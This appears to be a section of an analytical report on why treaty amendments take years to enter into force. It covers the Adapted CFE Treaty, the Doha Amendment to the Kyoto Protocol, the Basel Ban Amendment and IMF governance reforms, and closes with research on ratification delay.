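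By January 2002 Russia was reporting 1,294 tanks in the flank zone, against a limit of 1,300. Other parties could not verify this on site because nobody could guarantee inspectors' safety in Chechnya. NATO still accepted during 2002 that Russia had met the limits. At their Prague summit that November, NATO leaders declared that fulfilment of the remaining commitments on Georgia and Moldova "will create the conditions" for ratification.

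Kühn sees a steady increase in Western demands, but the record is less clear. The United States had already tied ratification to the Istanbul documents in June 2001, before Russia met the flank limits, and Helms had made his position known before anyone signed. Still, Russian officials who read NATO's first statements could reasonably have concluded that cutting their forces in the Caucasus would be enough.

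### The case for and against linkage

NATO governments held that the withdrawals were part of the deal. The events at Istanbul support this view, since Russia's promises allowed the signing to go ahead. Footnotes to the treaty's tables of ceilings also refer to most of the commitments in the Final Act. Vladislav Chernov, who represented Russia in the treaty's consultative group, partly agreed. He wrote in 2002 that the commitments were purely political but also "part of a package constituting an adapted-CFE unified regime".

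The troops also mattered to the treaty itself, because one of its main innovations was a rule requiring host-state consent. Dunay thought Russia's presence in Moldova already violated that rule. This is debatable, since the rule as he quotes it covers heavy equipment, which Russia had removed by then. But NATO had good reason to doubt the value of a consent rule if Russia was keeping soldiers in a neighbouring country against its government's wishes.

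Russian officials answered that the treaty and the promises were separate matters. The foreign ministry had taken this position before the summit, when it rejected a Moldovan plan to make ratification depend on withdrawal. In the statement attached to Russia's ratification in 2004, the lower house of parliament accused NATO members of inventing pretexts. It argued that the Final Act also committed every party to complete ratification without delay, and that NATO members had not done so.

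Russia also complained that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had joined NATO in 2004 with no treaty limits on their forces. All four had said they were ready to join the adapted treaty, but they could not apply until it entered into force. NATO's refusal to ratify it therefore prolonged the lack of limits.

Some Western specialists thought linkage did more harm than good. Kühn argued that the US Senate had held up arms control over two regional conflicts and its own quarrel with Clinton about Russia. There were also doubts within the alliance. In a report published in 2002, the German government attributed the linkage to "some States" and described the commitments as not relevant to the treaty.

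Dunay wanted NATO to ratify first. He thought the treaty had limited military importance by then, and Russia had met its numerical limits. Ratification in so many countries would take years, during which NATO could keep pressing Russia to withdraw. If Russia still refused, either Georgia or Moldova could block the treaty alone, because all 30 signatories had to ratify. He acknowledged a serious drawback. Once everyone else had ratified, these two small states would face the pressure to give way, and Russia would have less reason to leave.

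Georgia had told the parties in 2001 that its parliament would not ratify without full Russian withdrawal. NATO's linkage was therefore enough to block the treaty, but dropping it would not have brought the treaty into force. Dunay concluded that entry into force depended on Georgia. Ratification by NATO would have strengthened the case against Russia and might have earned some goodwill, but it would not have settled the dispute over the bases.

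Outside pressure produced some withdrawals. Russia sent trainloads of equipment out of Moldova just before the Istanbul summit and again before an OSCE ministerial meeting a year later, which suggests it cared about its reputation at these events. But most of the progress came before the Prague summit made full withdrawal a condition for ratification. In 2003 Russia slowed the removal of ammunition from Moldova, and the main later gain was the 2006 agreement with Georgia. The effect of linkage is hard to separate from that of ordinary diplomacy, but the timing supports the critics of linkage.

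### Suspension, countermeasures and withdrawal

In June 2007 Russia convened an extraordinary conference and presented six demands, including lower limits for NATO and entry into force of the adapted treaty, or at least its temporary application. None won full support, and the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank lists no provisional application. In July President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend the 1990 treaty, although its text provided only for withdrawal. On 12 December Russia stopped sending detailed data and accepting inspections.

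NATO meanwhile worked out a package of "parallel actions", under which its members would move towards ratification while Russia resolved the remaining issues in Georgia and Moldova. The package also addressed some of Russia's other concerns. This was a sensible approach because each side wanted the other to go first. But NATO offered Russia the package only after Putin's announcement, nearly five years after Prague. Discussion of how to bring the adapted treaty into force stopped after Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008.

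A second attempt, in 2010 and 2011, brought together the 30 parties and the six NATO members outside the treaty. It stalled because Russia would not accept the principle of host-state consent or resume compliance with the original treaty, according to the Arms Control Association. On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it would no longer accept Russian inspections or send Russia its annual data. Its allies took similar steps, but they and the United States continued to apply the treaty to the other parties. Russia kept attending the consultative group until March 2015.

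Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023, and the withdrawal took effect on 7 November. The notice cited NATO's enlargement, its members' failure to ratify the adapted treaty, and transfers of conventional arms, presumably those to Ukraine. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov put more weight on recent events, especially Finland's entry into NATO. Russia could still use the failed ratification to justify leaving almost 24 years after the signing, but that failure probably did not prompt the decision.

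NATO announced on the day of Russia's exit that its members would suspend the treaty. The American suspension took effect in December 2023 and the German one in April 2024. Graef found that 19 of the 29 remaining parties had notified the depositary of a suspension by the end of 2023. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Moldova had announced neither suspension nor termination, while Belarus had suspended the treaty only towards Poland and Czechia. The 1990 treaty therefore remained formally in force, but without Russia, whose forces had been its main concern.

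### Whether entry into force would have saved the treaty

Russia did not deposit its ratification until December 2004, so the adapted treaty could hardly have entered into force before 2005. That left about two and a half years before Putin announced the suspension. Entry into force in that period would have ended the outdated division of states into two groups, let the Baltic states apply to join, and removed Russia's most persuasive complaint.

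Lower limits would have had little effect on NATO. In January 2007 its members in the treaty held 61,281 pieces of treaty-limited equipment, about 60 per cent of their combined ceiling of 101,697. Russia was also within its overall limit. With so much room under the ceilings, the main loss in 2007 was the information from inspections and data exchanges. The adapted treaty might have kept that information flowing for a few more years.

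But the adaptation did not give Russia the collective cap on NATO, the regional limits on aircraft or the removal of the special limits on its flank territory that it had sought. Wilcox attributes Russia's acceptance of the text to weakness, since it needed Western help after its 1998 financial crisis. By 2007 Russia was stronger and was again asking for terms it had failed to get in 1999. Faster ratification would have made the bargain binding while Russia still wanted it, although Russia might have come to resent it anyway.

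The consent rule would have been a harder problem. Wilcox concludes that Russia abandoned the treaty because it wanted to dominate its neighbours, increasingly by using its armed forces. Graef gives more weight to the failure of Russia and the West to agree on Russia's place in Europe. On either account, a treaty that forbade Russia to station equipment in a neighbouring country without that country's consent would have come under severe strain in Georgia in 2008 and could hardly have survived the annexation of Crimea in 2014. Entry into force would probably only have delayed the treaty's collapse.

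### Why the flank agreement succeeded

The flank agreement needed ratification by the same 30 states, so the unanimity rule alone does not explain why the adaptation failed. One difference was that only the flank agreement had a deadline. Its provisional application was due to end on 15 May 1997, and senators who disliked the agreement risked losing something they wanted if they missed that date. The 1990 treaty remained in force without the adaptation, so NATO members could postpone ratification and still receive Russian data and inspect Russian forces, at least until 2007.

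The demands also differed in timing. In 1997 the Senate gave its consent and instructed the president to pursue Russian withdrawal afterwards, which let that amendment take effect while diplomats worked on the dispute. After Prague, NATO members would not consent until the withdrawal was complete, so the Adapted Treaty had to wait for an outcome that no single government could deliver.

Yet the success of 1997 also made the later failure more likely. Helms judged the adapted treaty by the 14 conditions, and Kühn regards them as the source of the Istanbul commitments. That view probably understates the role of Georgia and Moldova, which had their own reasons to want Russian troops gone. The conditions outlasted the flank dispute. Kühn noted in 2009 that they were still in force and that any attempt to revive the treaty would have to bypass the Senate or persuade Congress to drop the demand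 for Russian withdrawal.

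## Collecting enough acceptances: the Doha Amendment

Unlike the Adapted CFE Treaty, which all 30 signatories had to ratify, the Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol needed acceptance by only three quarters of the protocol's parties, so no single government could block it. It still took 2,945 days to enter into force, 23 days longer than the period it governed. Most of the states whose emissions it limited were slow to accept it, and the last acceptances it needed had to come from states with no limits.

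### A second set of targets

The Kyoto Protocol at first limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. On 8 December 2012, about three weeks before those limits expired, the parties adopted an amendment in Doha with new limits for 2013 to 2020. The text, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013), set the goal of cutting the participants' combined emissions by at least 18 per cent below 1990 levels. The goal for the first period had been an average cut of 5 per cent, according to IISD (2020), a policy institute that follows UN negotiations.

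Each participant's allowance was a percentage of its emissions in a base year, normally 1990, multiplied by eight. For example, a country with base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and a target of 80 per cent could emit 640 million tonnes over the eight-year period. Each participant held its allowance as tradable units, and after 2020 it had to retire, or permanently give up, enough of them to cover its emissions. A country that exceeded its allowance could buy units from another participant or credits from emission-cutting projects in developing countries. Compliance therefore depended on total emissions over the eight years, which nobody could calculate until the period was over.

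The amendment contained targets for 37 states and for the European Union as a bloc. The EU and its members had a target of 80 per cent, Norway 84 and Australia 99.5. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but took no second target. Canada's withdrawal took effect a week after the Doha conference, and the United States had never ratified the protocol. The countries then expected to take part produced about 13 per cent of global carbon dioxide emissions in 2011, according to an estimate in an Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2012).

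Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had targets in the Doha Amendment but never accepted it, according to UNFCCC's *Status of submission and review of reports under the Kyoto Protocol* (2025). A likely reason is a clause that cancelled any part of a country's new allowance above its average emissions in 2008 to 2010. Emissions in the former Soviet states had fallen steeply since 1990, so targets measured against 1990 could otherwise have given them a large surplus to sell. In a footnote to the amendment, Ukraine rejected any cancellation of "this legitimately acquired sovereign property".

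### From four acceptances to 144

The amendment needed 144 acceptances, and the EU's instrument did not count towards that total because its member states each deposited one. Even if all 37 states with targets had accepted immediately, the amendment would still have needed 107 acceptances from states without targets.

Eleven months after adoption, only Barbados, Mauritius and the United Arab Emirates had accepted the amendment, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2014). Bangladesh followed on 13 November 2013, while the parties were meeting in Warsaw. None of the four had an emissions target. The following totals come from the deposit dates in the party list of the Dutch Treaty Database's *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol*.

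| Date | Acceptances counted towards the threshold | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2013 | 4 | 140 |
| 31 December 2014 | 23 | 121 |
| 31 December 2015 | 59 | 85 |
| 31 December 2016 | 75 | 69 |
| 8 August 2017 | 80 | 64 |
| 30 November 2017 | 95 | 49 |
| 31 December 2017 | 107 | 37 |
| 20 November 2018 | 121 | 23 |
| 31 December 2019 | 134 | 10 |
| 2 October 2020 | 144 | 0 |

Some published totals are one higher because they include the EU. IISD (2017) counted 80 acceptances in August 2017, and IISD counted 95 by the end of that November, which matches the party list. But IISD (2018) reported 122 a year later and put the shortfall at 22, when it was 23.

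Jamaica's deposit on 1 October 2020 brought the total to 144 with the EU included, and IISD reported that the amendment passed the threshold that day. The depositary's notice, the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020), gives the date as 2 October, when Nigeria deposited its acceptance. After the protocol's 90-day wait, the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period its targets covered. If Nigeria had deposited a day later, the amendment would have taken effect on 1 January 2021, after the targets had expired.

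The party list shows that the number of states outside the EU accepting the amendment each year fell from 34 in 2015 to 14 in 2016 and nine in 2017. In December 2015, the parties to the climate convention had adopted the Paris Agreement, with national pledges for the years after 2020. Governments with limited time for climate treaties probably gave priority to the new agreement, although the dates alone cannot prove this.

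### The EU's deposit and Poland's

The EU, its 28 members and Iceland had agreed to meet their targets jointly. The European Commission explained in *EU to conclude ratification for second Kyoto Protocol commitment period* (2017) that this required 30 separate ratification procedures, one for each of them. It planned to deposit the EU's instrument once all 30 were complete. The amendment also required states with a joint agreement to notify the secretariat of its terms when they deposited their acceptances, which gave them a practical reason to act together.

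Hungary, Iceland and Cyprus deposited their acceptances of the Doha Amendment in 2015, and Romania and Italy followed in 2016. Italy declared that its obligations would take effect only when the EU and every member state had deposited, so its early acceptance counted toward the total needed for entry into force but did not bind Italy any sooner. Another 22 EU members deposited theirs between 14 November and 21 December 2017. The EU deposited its own on 21 December, five years after the Doha conference.

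Poland was the only EU member that had not yet accepted the amendment when its president signed the ratification bill in March 2018. Barteczko (2018), in *Poland's president signs bill on global climate deal amendment*, reported for Reuters that the EU could not accept the amendment as a bloc until every member had done so. The party list contradicts this, since it shows that the EU had deposited its instrument three months before the signing. Poland deposited its own on 28 September 2018.

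The EU went ahead without Poland, so it did not need all 30 procedures to be complete. The other governments may have waited for Poland until late 2017 and then given up, which would make Poland partly responsible for their late deposits as well as its own. The cluster of deposit dates in November and December is consistent with this explanation, but also with a deadline agreed among governments that had all been slow. In most member states, at least one parliament or ministry had taken years over a text that required no new European climate law.

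Poland's main concern was energy. Its president's office said Poland would add a declaration securing its right to choose its own energy sources, but the declaration it deposited is milder. It notes that the amendment has significant implications for members' choice of energy sources and calls for "consistent cooperation" within the EU. Like Italy, Poland also said that it could perform its obligations only once the EU and all the members had deposited their acceptances, and its own deposit fulfilled that condition.

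The EU's lateness did not directly delay the amendment's entry into force. Poland's acceptance brought the total to 116 and was the last from a state with a target. The remaining 28 all came from states without targets. If every EU member had deposited in 2013, Nigeria's instrument would still have been the 144th, unless the EU's example had persuaded other governments to accept sooner.

There is little sign that states outside the EU were waiting for it to accept. Nine of them accepted in 2017, 14 in 2018 and 12 in 2019, so the EU's deposit in 2017 produced at most a small increase. An earlier deposit, in 2014 or 2015, might have helped, since interest was higher then.

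### States with nothing to implement

The amendment required no emission cuts from developing countries. For most of them, acceptance meant taking a text through the cabinet or parliament so that limits on other countries' emissions could become binding. Each government could also expect its own acceptance to make no difference to the outcome, since 144 were needed. A government with few treaty lawyers therefore had good reason to deal with other business first.

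Decision 1/CMP.8, by which the parties adopted the amendment, removed another possible incentive to ratify it. Paragraph 12 allowed developing countries to continue hosting projects that earned carbon credits, and to register new ones, from January 2013 without first accepting the amendment. This kept investment flowing before the amendment entered into force.

Climate Action Network's *KP2* (2018), a newsletter by environmental groups at the UN talks, called the result a paradox. It found "well over 22 ratification candidates" among the countries and groups that most often demanded entry into force. Qatar, which had hosted the Doha conference, had not accepted the amendment either. It did so on 28 October 2020, almost four weeks after the amendment passed the threshold. Because of the 90-day wait, the amendment did not bind Qatar until 26 January 2021, after the second period had ended.

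Dislike of the text does not explain the gap well, because states could accept the amendment and attach their criticisms. Micronesia, Nauru and the Solomon Islands accepted in 2014 while declaring that the targets were inadequate to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. Venezuela accepted in 2018 but refused to endorse the carbon markets.

Outside pressure had more effect as the deadline approached. Patricia Espinosa, then head of the UN climate secretariat, urged governments in September 2020 to finish their domestic procedures, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). Bolivia, Angola, Ghana, Jamaica and Nigeria deposited their acceptances within 16 days. Some must have begun their procedures earlier, but the rush suggests that a deadline and direct requests could have produced acceptances sooner.

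Most of the states whose acceptances counted toward the threshold would have no new duties under the amendment. If it had instead needed acceptance by three quarters of the 37 states with targets, or 28 of them, it would have reached that number on 21 December 2017. With the same 90-day wait, it would have entered into force on 21 March 2018, more than two and a half years earlier than it did. It would still have been more than five years late, because the states with targets were themselves slow to accept it.

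### Implementing the targets before they were binding

The parties knew in Doha that the amendment could not enter into force before the new period began. Decision 1/CMP.8 therefore gave them two ways to act in the meantime. Under paragraph 5, a party could apply the amendment provisionally and notify the depositary. Under paragraph 6, any party that did not do so "will implement" its commitments from 1 January 2013 in line with its national legislation or domestic processes.

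Paragraph 6 was the easier choice because a government did not have to announce anything or accept an international obligation before its parliament had approved it. But it gave other governments a weaker assurance. A party was to act within its existing law, and the decision had no provision for what would happen if that law was insufficient or a new government repealed it.

Few parties, if any, seem to have used paragraph 5. The Dutch Treaty Database lists declarations by 14 parties, but none is a notice of provisional application, and neither UNFCCC nor IISD mentions such notices in its accounts of the amendment's progress. This evidence is incomplete, because the Netherlands is not the amendment's depositary and its database may omit such notices.

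The EU's approach corresponds to paragraph 6. When it accepted the amendment in 2017, the EU declared that the legally binding instruments for carrying out its commitment "are already in force". EU law therefore set enforceable limits for European companies and national governments, although the amendment did not yet bind the EU internationally.

The accounting also began before the amendment was in force. A companion decision in Doha required participants to report by 15 April 2015 how they had calculated their allowances. By then only three states with targets (Monaco, Norway and Liechtenstein) had accepted the amendment. A later draft decision from the UNFCCC talks set out how to read references to the amended provisions until they became law.

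### Emissions and the compliance review

By 2018, emissions from countries with targets were 25.3 per cent below 1990 levels, according to the UNFCCC's *Kyoto’s Second Phase Emission Reductions Achievable But Greater Ambition Needed*. Climate Home News gives the same figure for 37 countries. These appear to include Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, so some of the reduction came from states that never accepted the amendment and had already cut much of their emissions in the 1990s.

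The targets depend on emissions over all eight years, not in a single year. UNFCCC's *Emission Reductions under the Kyoto Protocol Pave the Way for Increased Ambition* (2024), issued after the final review, reports that the developed countries that took part reduced emissions by an annual average of 22 per cent over that period. The EU's average was 23 per cent. The collective goal was 18 per cent, so the participants emitted roughly 5 per cent less than it allowed.

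A briefing by the Air Pollution & Climate Secretariat (AirClim, 2024) credits the good overall result mainly to the EU and the United Kingdom. Norway and Switzerland exceeded their own allowances and had to use the trading mechanisms to meet their targets.

The formal check took much longer. After experts reviewed the emissions data for 2020, participants had until 9 September 2023 to buy and sell units, according to UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2024). All 35 parties with binding targets (the EU and 34 states) then reported how many units they had retired, though Cyprus and the EU did so late. Review teams examined the reports in February 2024 and published their findings between April and June.

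The reviewers raised a possible breach by only one party, Liechtenstein. It had not retired any units, which put it in breach whatever its actual emissions were. The enforcement branch of the protocol's compliance committee noted in its final decision (published by UNFCCC) that Liechtenstein blamed "unforeseen internal challenges and administrative gaps". The branch had recorded in its preliminary finding (UNFCCC, 2024) that Liechtenstein was willing to retire the units as soon as the rules allowed it again.

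Liechtenstein submitted an action plan in May 2025, and the branch settled the matter that September. UNFCCC's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025) says the committee then saw no need to schedule further meetings. The review ended nearly five years after the period it covered. It found no deliberate refusal to comply, but it was not a severe test of the compliance system because most participants had easily met their targets.

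### Whether the delay did any harm

Climate Home News called the amendment's entry into force "mostly symbolic". This seems largely right for emissions, since many of the targets repeated goals that governments had already set. Footnotes to the amendment describe Australia's target as consistent with its existing pledge to cut emissions by 5 per cent from 2000 levels, and Norway's as consistent with its pledge of a 30 per cent cut by 2020. A European declaration in the same document refers to climate legislation for 2013 to 2020 that the EU had already passed.

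The participants would probably have cut their emissions by about as much if the amendment had entered into force in 2014, or never. In November 2017, when few EU members had deposited their acceptances, the European climate commissioner Miguel Arias Cañete said that the EU was already exceeding its target. Australia expected to beat its target by a wide margin and proposed counting the surplus towards its 2030 target under the Paris Agreement. Nine law professors objected that this would be inconsistent with international law.

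This result depends on the targets having been modest. A government doesn't need an international obligation to implement a target it expects to meet anyway. If the amendment had required an expensive policy change, domestic opponents could have pointed out for eight years that their country was not yet bound. The Doha record is therefore weak evidence that a similar delay would be harmless for a more demanding amendment.

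The delay also prevented the use of a procedure for tightening the targets. A participant could propose a lower limit for itself, and the proposal would pass unless more than three quarters of the parties present and voting objected. The new limit would then bind the participant from the following 1 January without another round of ratifications. But this procedure was part of the amendment, which did not take effect until 31 December 2020. The earliest a stricter limit could have become binding under it was therefore 1 January 2021, after the period had ended.

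The practical loss was probably small. Participants could still tighten their targets voluntarily, and Decision 1/CMP.8 asked each to reconsider its target by 2014, but they showed little interest in doing so. The EU had offered to raise its cut from 20 to 30 per cent only if other developed countries made comparable reductions and developing countries contributed adequately. At the Warsaw conference in 2013, developing countries asked for a separate agenda item on organising the ministerial meeting on stricter targets, but the parties could not agree to include it.

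The delay caused a more concrete problem with carbon credits. Under paragraph 14 of the decision, a participant could count credits from projects in developing countries towards its target only after the amendment had entered into force for it. This restricted countries such as Norway and Switzerland, which needed outside units to comply. The amendment took effect in time for them because they did not have to settle their accounts until September 2023. If it had never entered into force, they would have had no legal basis for using these credits, but also no binding target to meet.

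The same timing protected the compliance system. IISD reported that the UNFCCC said in 2020 that entry into force would let the compliance committee "fully fulfill its legal functions". One of those functions was the final comparison of emissions with retired units, which could begin only after 2020 anyway, so entry into force on the last day of the period preserved most of the amendment's legal value. After a few more months of delay, the enforcement branch could have had to judge states by targets that were never law during the period.

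The damage to trust is harder to measure. Climate Action Network warned in 2018 that failure to ratify would set "a worrying precedent" for the Paris Agreement. In 2020 Mark Lutes, a climate policy adviser at WWF, wrote that entry into force would show that governments took their pre-2020 commitments seriously. Both organisations were campaigning for ratification, so their statements are not independent evidence of how governments reacted. Many of the countries that complained most about unfulfilled promises had also failed to accept the amendment, which weakened their case against Europe.

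Critics in developing countries had a better argument about participation. *Major Developed Countries Cut Emissions by Just 3.7%* (2021), by the Indian research institute CEEW, found that a group of major developed countries, including the whole G7, had cut emissions by only that amount between 1990 and 2019. CEEW attributed this mainly to the use of loopholes and to some large economies not having Kyoto targets. Faster ratification would not have answered this complaint, since Canada, Japan, Russia and the United States would still have had no targets for the second period.

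## Estimating how long an amendment will take

The Doha Amendment's lag of 2,945 days was long but not extreme. Some amendments have entered into force in about a year, and one took 24 years. The table lists ten amendments in order of lag.

| Amendment | Adopted | Threshold | In force | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Convention waste lists (2019) | May 2019 | None; binds parties that do not object | 24 March 2020 | About 315 |
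| Basel Convention waste lists (2002) | December 2002 | None; binds parties that do not object | 20 November 2003 | About 340 |
| CFE flank agreement | May 1996 | All 30 parties | May 1997 | About 350 |
| Basel Convention waste lists (2013) | May 2013 | None; binds parties that do not object | 27 May 2014 | About 380 |
| IMF Voice and Participation Amendment | April 2008 | Three fifths of members, with 85% of votes | 3 March 2011 | About 1,050 |
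| IMF Board Reform Amendment | 15 December 2010 | Three fifths of members, with 85% of votes | 26 January 2016 | 1,868 |
| Larger committee for the Convention on the Rights of the Child | December 1995 | Two thirds of parties | 18 November 2002 | About 2,500 |
| Doha Amendment | 8 December 2012 | 144 acceptances | 31 December 2020 | 2,945 |
| Basel Ban Amendment | 22 September 1995 | Three quarters of the 1995 parties | 5 December 2019 | 8,840 |
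| Adapted CFE Treaty | 19 November 1999 | All 30 parties | Never | None |

Lags marked "about" start from the month of adoption, not the exact day. The dates for the three changes to the Basel waste lists come from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendments to the Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements* (2024).

The average lag of these ten amendments is no guide to how long the next one will take. Several are well known only because they took so long, while amendments that take effect on time attract little attention. The average would also exclude the worst outcomes, such as the Adapted CFE Treaty, which has no lag to count because it never entered into force.

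Comparing rows is more useful. The flank agreement and the Adapted CFE Treaty had the same threshold but different outcomes. The same was true of the two IMF amendments, the second of which took almost twice as long as the first. A threshold therefore limits how fast an amendment can take effect but does not determine the lag.

### The Basel Ban and the disputed count

The Basel Convention of 1989 controls the movement of hazardous waste across borders. Its Ban Amendment bars Liechtenstein and members of the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from exporting such waste to any other state, whether for disposal or recycling. According to the convention's secretariat, the parties first adopted the ban as a conference decision in March 1994 and turned it into an amendment in 1995. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Basel Convention on the Control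 of Transboundary Movements* (2024) gives 5 December 2019 as the date the amendment entered into force.

The convention required acceptance by three quarters of the parties but did not make clear which parties to count. Some governments counted the states that were parties when the conference adopted the amendment. Others counted all the parties at the time of each new acceptance, a group that kept growing.

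In 2004 the secretariat asked the UN Office of Legal Affairs for advice, which the Basel Convention website reproduces. The lawyers found no guidance in the convention's text or negotiating records, so they applied the Secretary-General's usual "current time" approach. The convention then had 159 parties, so the amendment needed 120 acceptances. By contrast, *Ban Ratification Deposit Box*, by the campaign group Basel Action Network, counts 87 parties in September 1995, which would make the requirement 66.

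The UN lawyers added in 2007 that their method applied only if the parties had not expressed a clear view. The parties could therefore settle the matter themselves, but they did not do so until 2011. After several meetings without agreement, Indonesia and Switzerland led an informal initiative that produced a compromise. The Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment* provided that the amendment would take effect once ratified by three quarters of the countries that were parties when it was adopted. The same decision called for regional meetings, country studies and help for governments with legal or technical difficulties. It also reassured opponents that the new interpretation did not compel any party to ratify.

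Croatia's ratification on 6 September 2019 gave the amendment the number of ratifications it required, according to Basel Action Network's *Ban Amendment*. Digital Watch's *Basel Ban Amendment becomes law* reports that Croatia was the 97th country to ratify. If 66 of the 97 were parties in 1995, the other 31 joined later, and their ratifications did not count towards the threshold.

Judging by the dates, the dispute probably did not cause the 24-year lag directly. Even if everyone had agreed on the fixed count in 1995, the amendment would still have needed the 66th acceptance from that group, which arrived in 2019. Some time after the 2011 decision, Basel Action Network counted only 51. An earlier settlement could have shortened the lag only by encouraging governments to ratify sooner. That is plausible, since a government has little reason to hurry when the number of acceptances required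 keeps rising, but it cannot be confirmed from the record.

The 2011 decision greatly shortened the wait for the amendment to take effect. InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, listed 104 parties to the amendment in July 2026. The UN method required 120 in 2004, so under that method the ban would still not be in force.

Cost probably explains part of the delay. Digital Watch contrasts large economies such as Canada, Japan and Australia, whose waste exports the ban would restrict, with the 97 countries that have ratified the amendment. The large economies can decline to ratify and keep exporting under the older rules.

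### The IMF reform and the United States Congress

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial difficulty. Each member has a quota, a financial contribution that also largely determines its voting power. In December 2010 the members' governors approved doubling total quotas and shifting more than 6 per cent of quota shares to emerging and developing economies. They also approved the Board Reform Amendment, under which members would elect the whole executive board. According to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016), the quota increases could not take effect until the amendment did.

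The IMF (2010) announced that governors with 95.32 per cent of the votes had backed the package. The United States held about 17 per cent, so its governor must have been among them. The amendment needed acceptance by 113 members with 85 per cent of the votes, and members were to make their best efforts to finish ratification by October 2012.

| Date | Members accepting | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
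| 12 December 2011 | 38 | 30.08% |
| Later count, 2012 | 129 | 70.2% |
| Mid-January 2014 | 141 | 76.1% |
| 21 January 2016 | 149 | 94.04% |

After a year, the IMF had received only 38 acceptances (IMF 2011). Four months before the October 2012 target, IMF staff warned that 75 members had yet to provide a valid acceptance or consent. Many governments then acted, and by a later IMF count the number of accepting members had passed the threshold, but their share of the votes had not. That share rose by only about six percentage points over the following year or so.

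The amendment lacked the necessary votes because the United States had not accepted it. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* lists the United States as having 16.74 per cent of the votes. If every other member had accepted, the total would have been 83.26 per cent, short of the required 85 per cent. The IMF's *Press Release No. 14/22* (2014) noted that the amendment needed American acceptance.

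The American government was a leading supporter of the reform, but US law does not let the president accept an IMF amendment without authorisation from Congress. According to the footnotes to *After Lengthy Delay, Congress Approves IMF Governance Reforms* (2017), the Senate left the reform out of an aid bill for Ukraine in March 2014, and Congress approved it in December 2015 as part of a large spending act. The amendment entered into force less than six weeks after the IMF welcomed the vote.

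The cost to the United States does not explain the delay well. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015) found that total American commitments to the IMF would not increase, because the American quota would rise from about $58.5 billion to $115.2 billion while a separate American credit line to the IMF would fall by a matching amount, from $95.9 billion to $39.1 billion. Critics had other complaints, including an exemption in the IMF's lending rules that had allowed a very large loan to Greece in 2010. The IMF changed those rules in January 2016, just as the reform took effect, which suggests that lending policy had become part of the bargain.

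The delay also held up the IMF's next quota review. The IMF postponed work on it to concentrate on completing the 2010 package, and moved the review's deadline from January 2014 to January 2015.

An observer would not have predicted a five-year lag from the voting rules alone. The Voice and Participation Amendment, which the governors approved in April 2008, needed the same 85 per cent. It entered into force in under three years, with acceptances from 117 members, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. Both amendments needed American acceptance, but it came much sooner for the earlier one.

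The IMF is again waiting on Congress, this time to approve a quota increase agreed in 2023. The increase is not an amendment, but it needs the consent of members with 85 per cent of total quotas (IMF 2025), and the United States holds 17.42 per cent, enough to block it. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) moved the deadline from November 2025 to May 2026, and Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* reports a further extension to November 2026. The journalist David Lawder reported that an American spending bill passed in March 2026 had left out the increase, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was committed to getting it through Congress.

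### Two fast treaties

The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than 11 months after its adoption. It needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of global emissions. Each country chose its own emissions pledge, so ratification rarely committed a government to a target it disliked.

The High Seas Treaty, on protecting marine life outside national waters, took longer but was still quick by the table's standards. States adopted it on 19 June 2023. The High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker* records the 60th ratification on 19 September 2025 and entry into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. That was 943 days after adoption.

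Negotiators of a new treaty can choose how many ratifications it needs to enter into force, and that choice can make a large difference to how long it takes. The High Seas Treaty, for example, needed 60 ratifications and collected them in 27 months. The Doha Amendment was somewhat slower, with 59 acceptances after just under 37 months. If it had also needed only 60, it would probably have entered into force in 2016.

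However, a treaty with a low fixed number, such as 60 parties, takes effect while most of the world's states are still not bound by it. This matters little if the obligations are useful among a small group, but it matters a great deal if the states that stay out can undo what the others achieve.

### Research on ratification delay

Larger datasets give a better idea of what is typical. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) covers 2,595 bilateral investment treaties signed between 1959 and 2007. These treaties protect each country's companies when they invest in the other. Because the treaties have similar contents, differences in how long ratification took are more likely to come from the countries than from the text.

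For each treaty, the study counted the months from signature to entry into force, which requires ratification by both sides. It used a Cox model, which estimates how various factors change the chance that a pending treaty will enter into force in the next month. Unlike an average of completed waits, the model can include treaties that were still waiting in 2007, such as one between France and Chad that had waited since 1960.

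About half the treaties entered into force within two years. The formal procedure for ratification was the strongest institutional influence. The researchers scored each country from zero, where the government needs no legislative approval, to three, where it needs more than a simple majority in at least one house. They gave each treaty the higher of its two countries' scores, assuming that the slower partner determines the date. The model predicted that almost all treaties with a score of zero would enter into force within five years, but only about half of those with a score of two, which means simple majorities in two houses.

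Governments that faced more political opponents with the power to block decisions ratified more slowly. The model predicted that about 50 per cent of treaties would enter into force within five years when such constraints were low, and about 25 per cent when they were high. Neither figure is a good forecast, since at least 70 per cent of all the treaties in the study entered into force in that time, so the difference between the two is more informative.

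Treaties also took effect sooner between allies and between states that voted alike at the UN. Countries with larger economies were faster, probably because they have more officials to handle treaties and to spot problems in advance. A country's past behaviour was another guide. Japan had brought all 15 of its signed investment treaties into force, while Brazil had signed 14 and ratified none.

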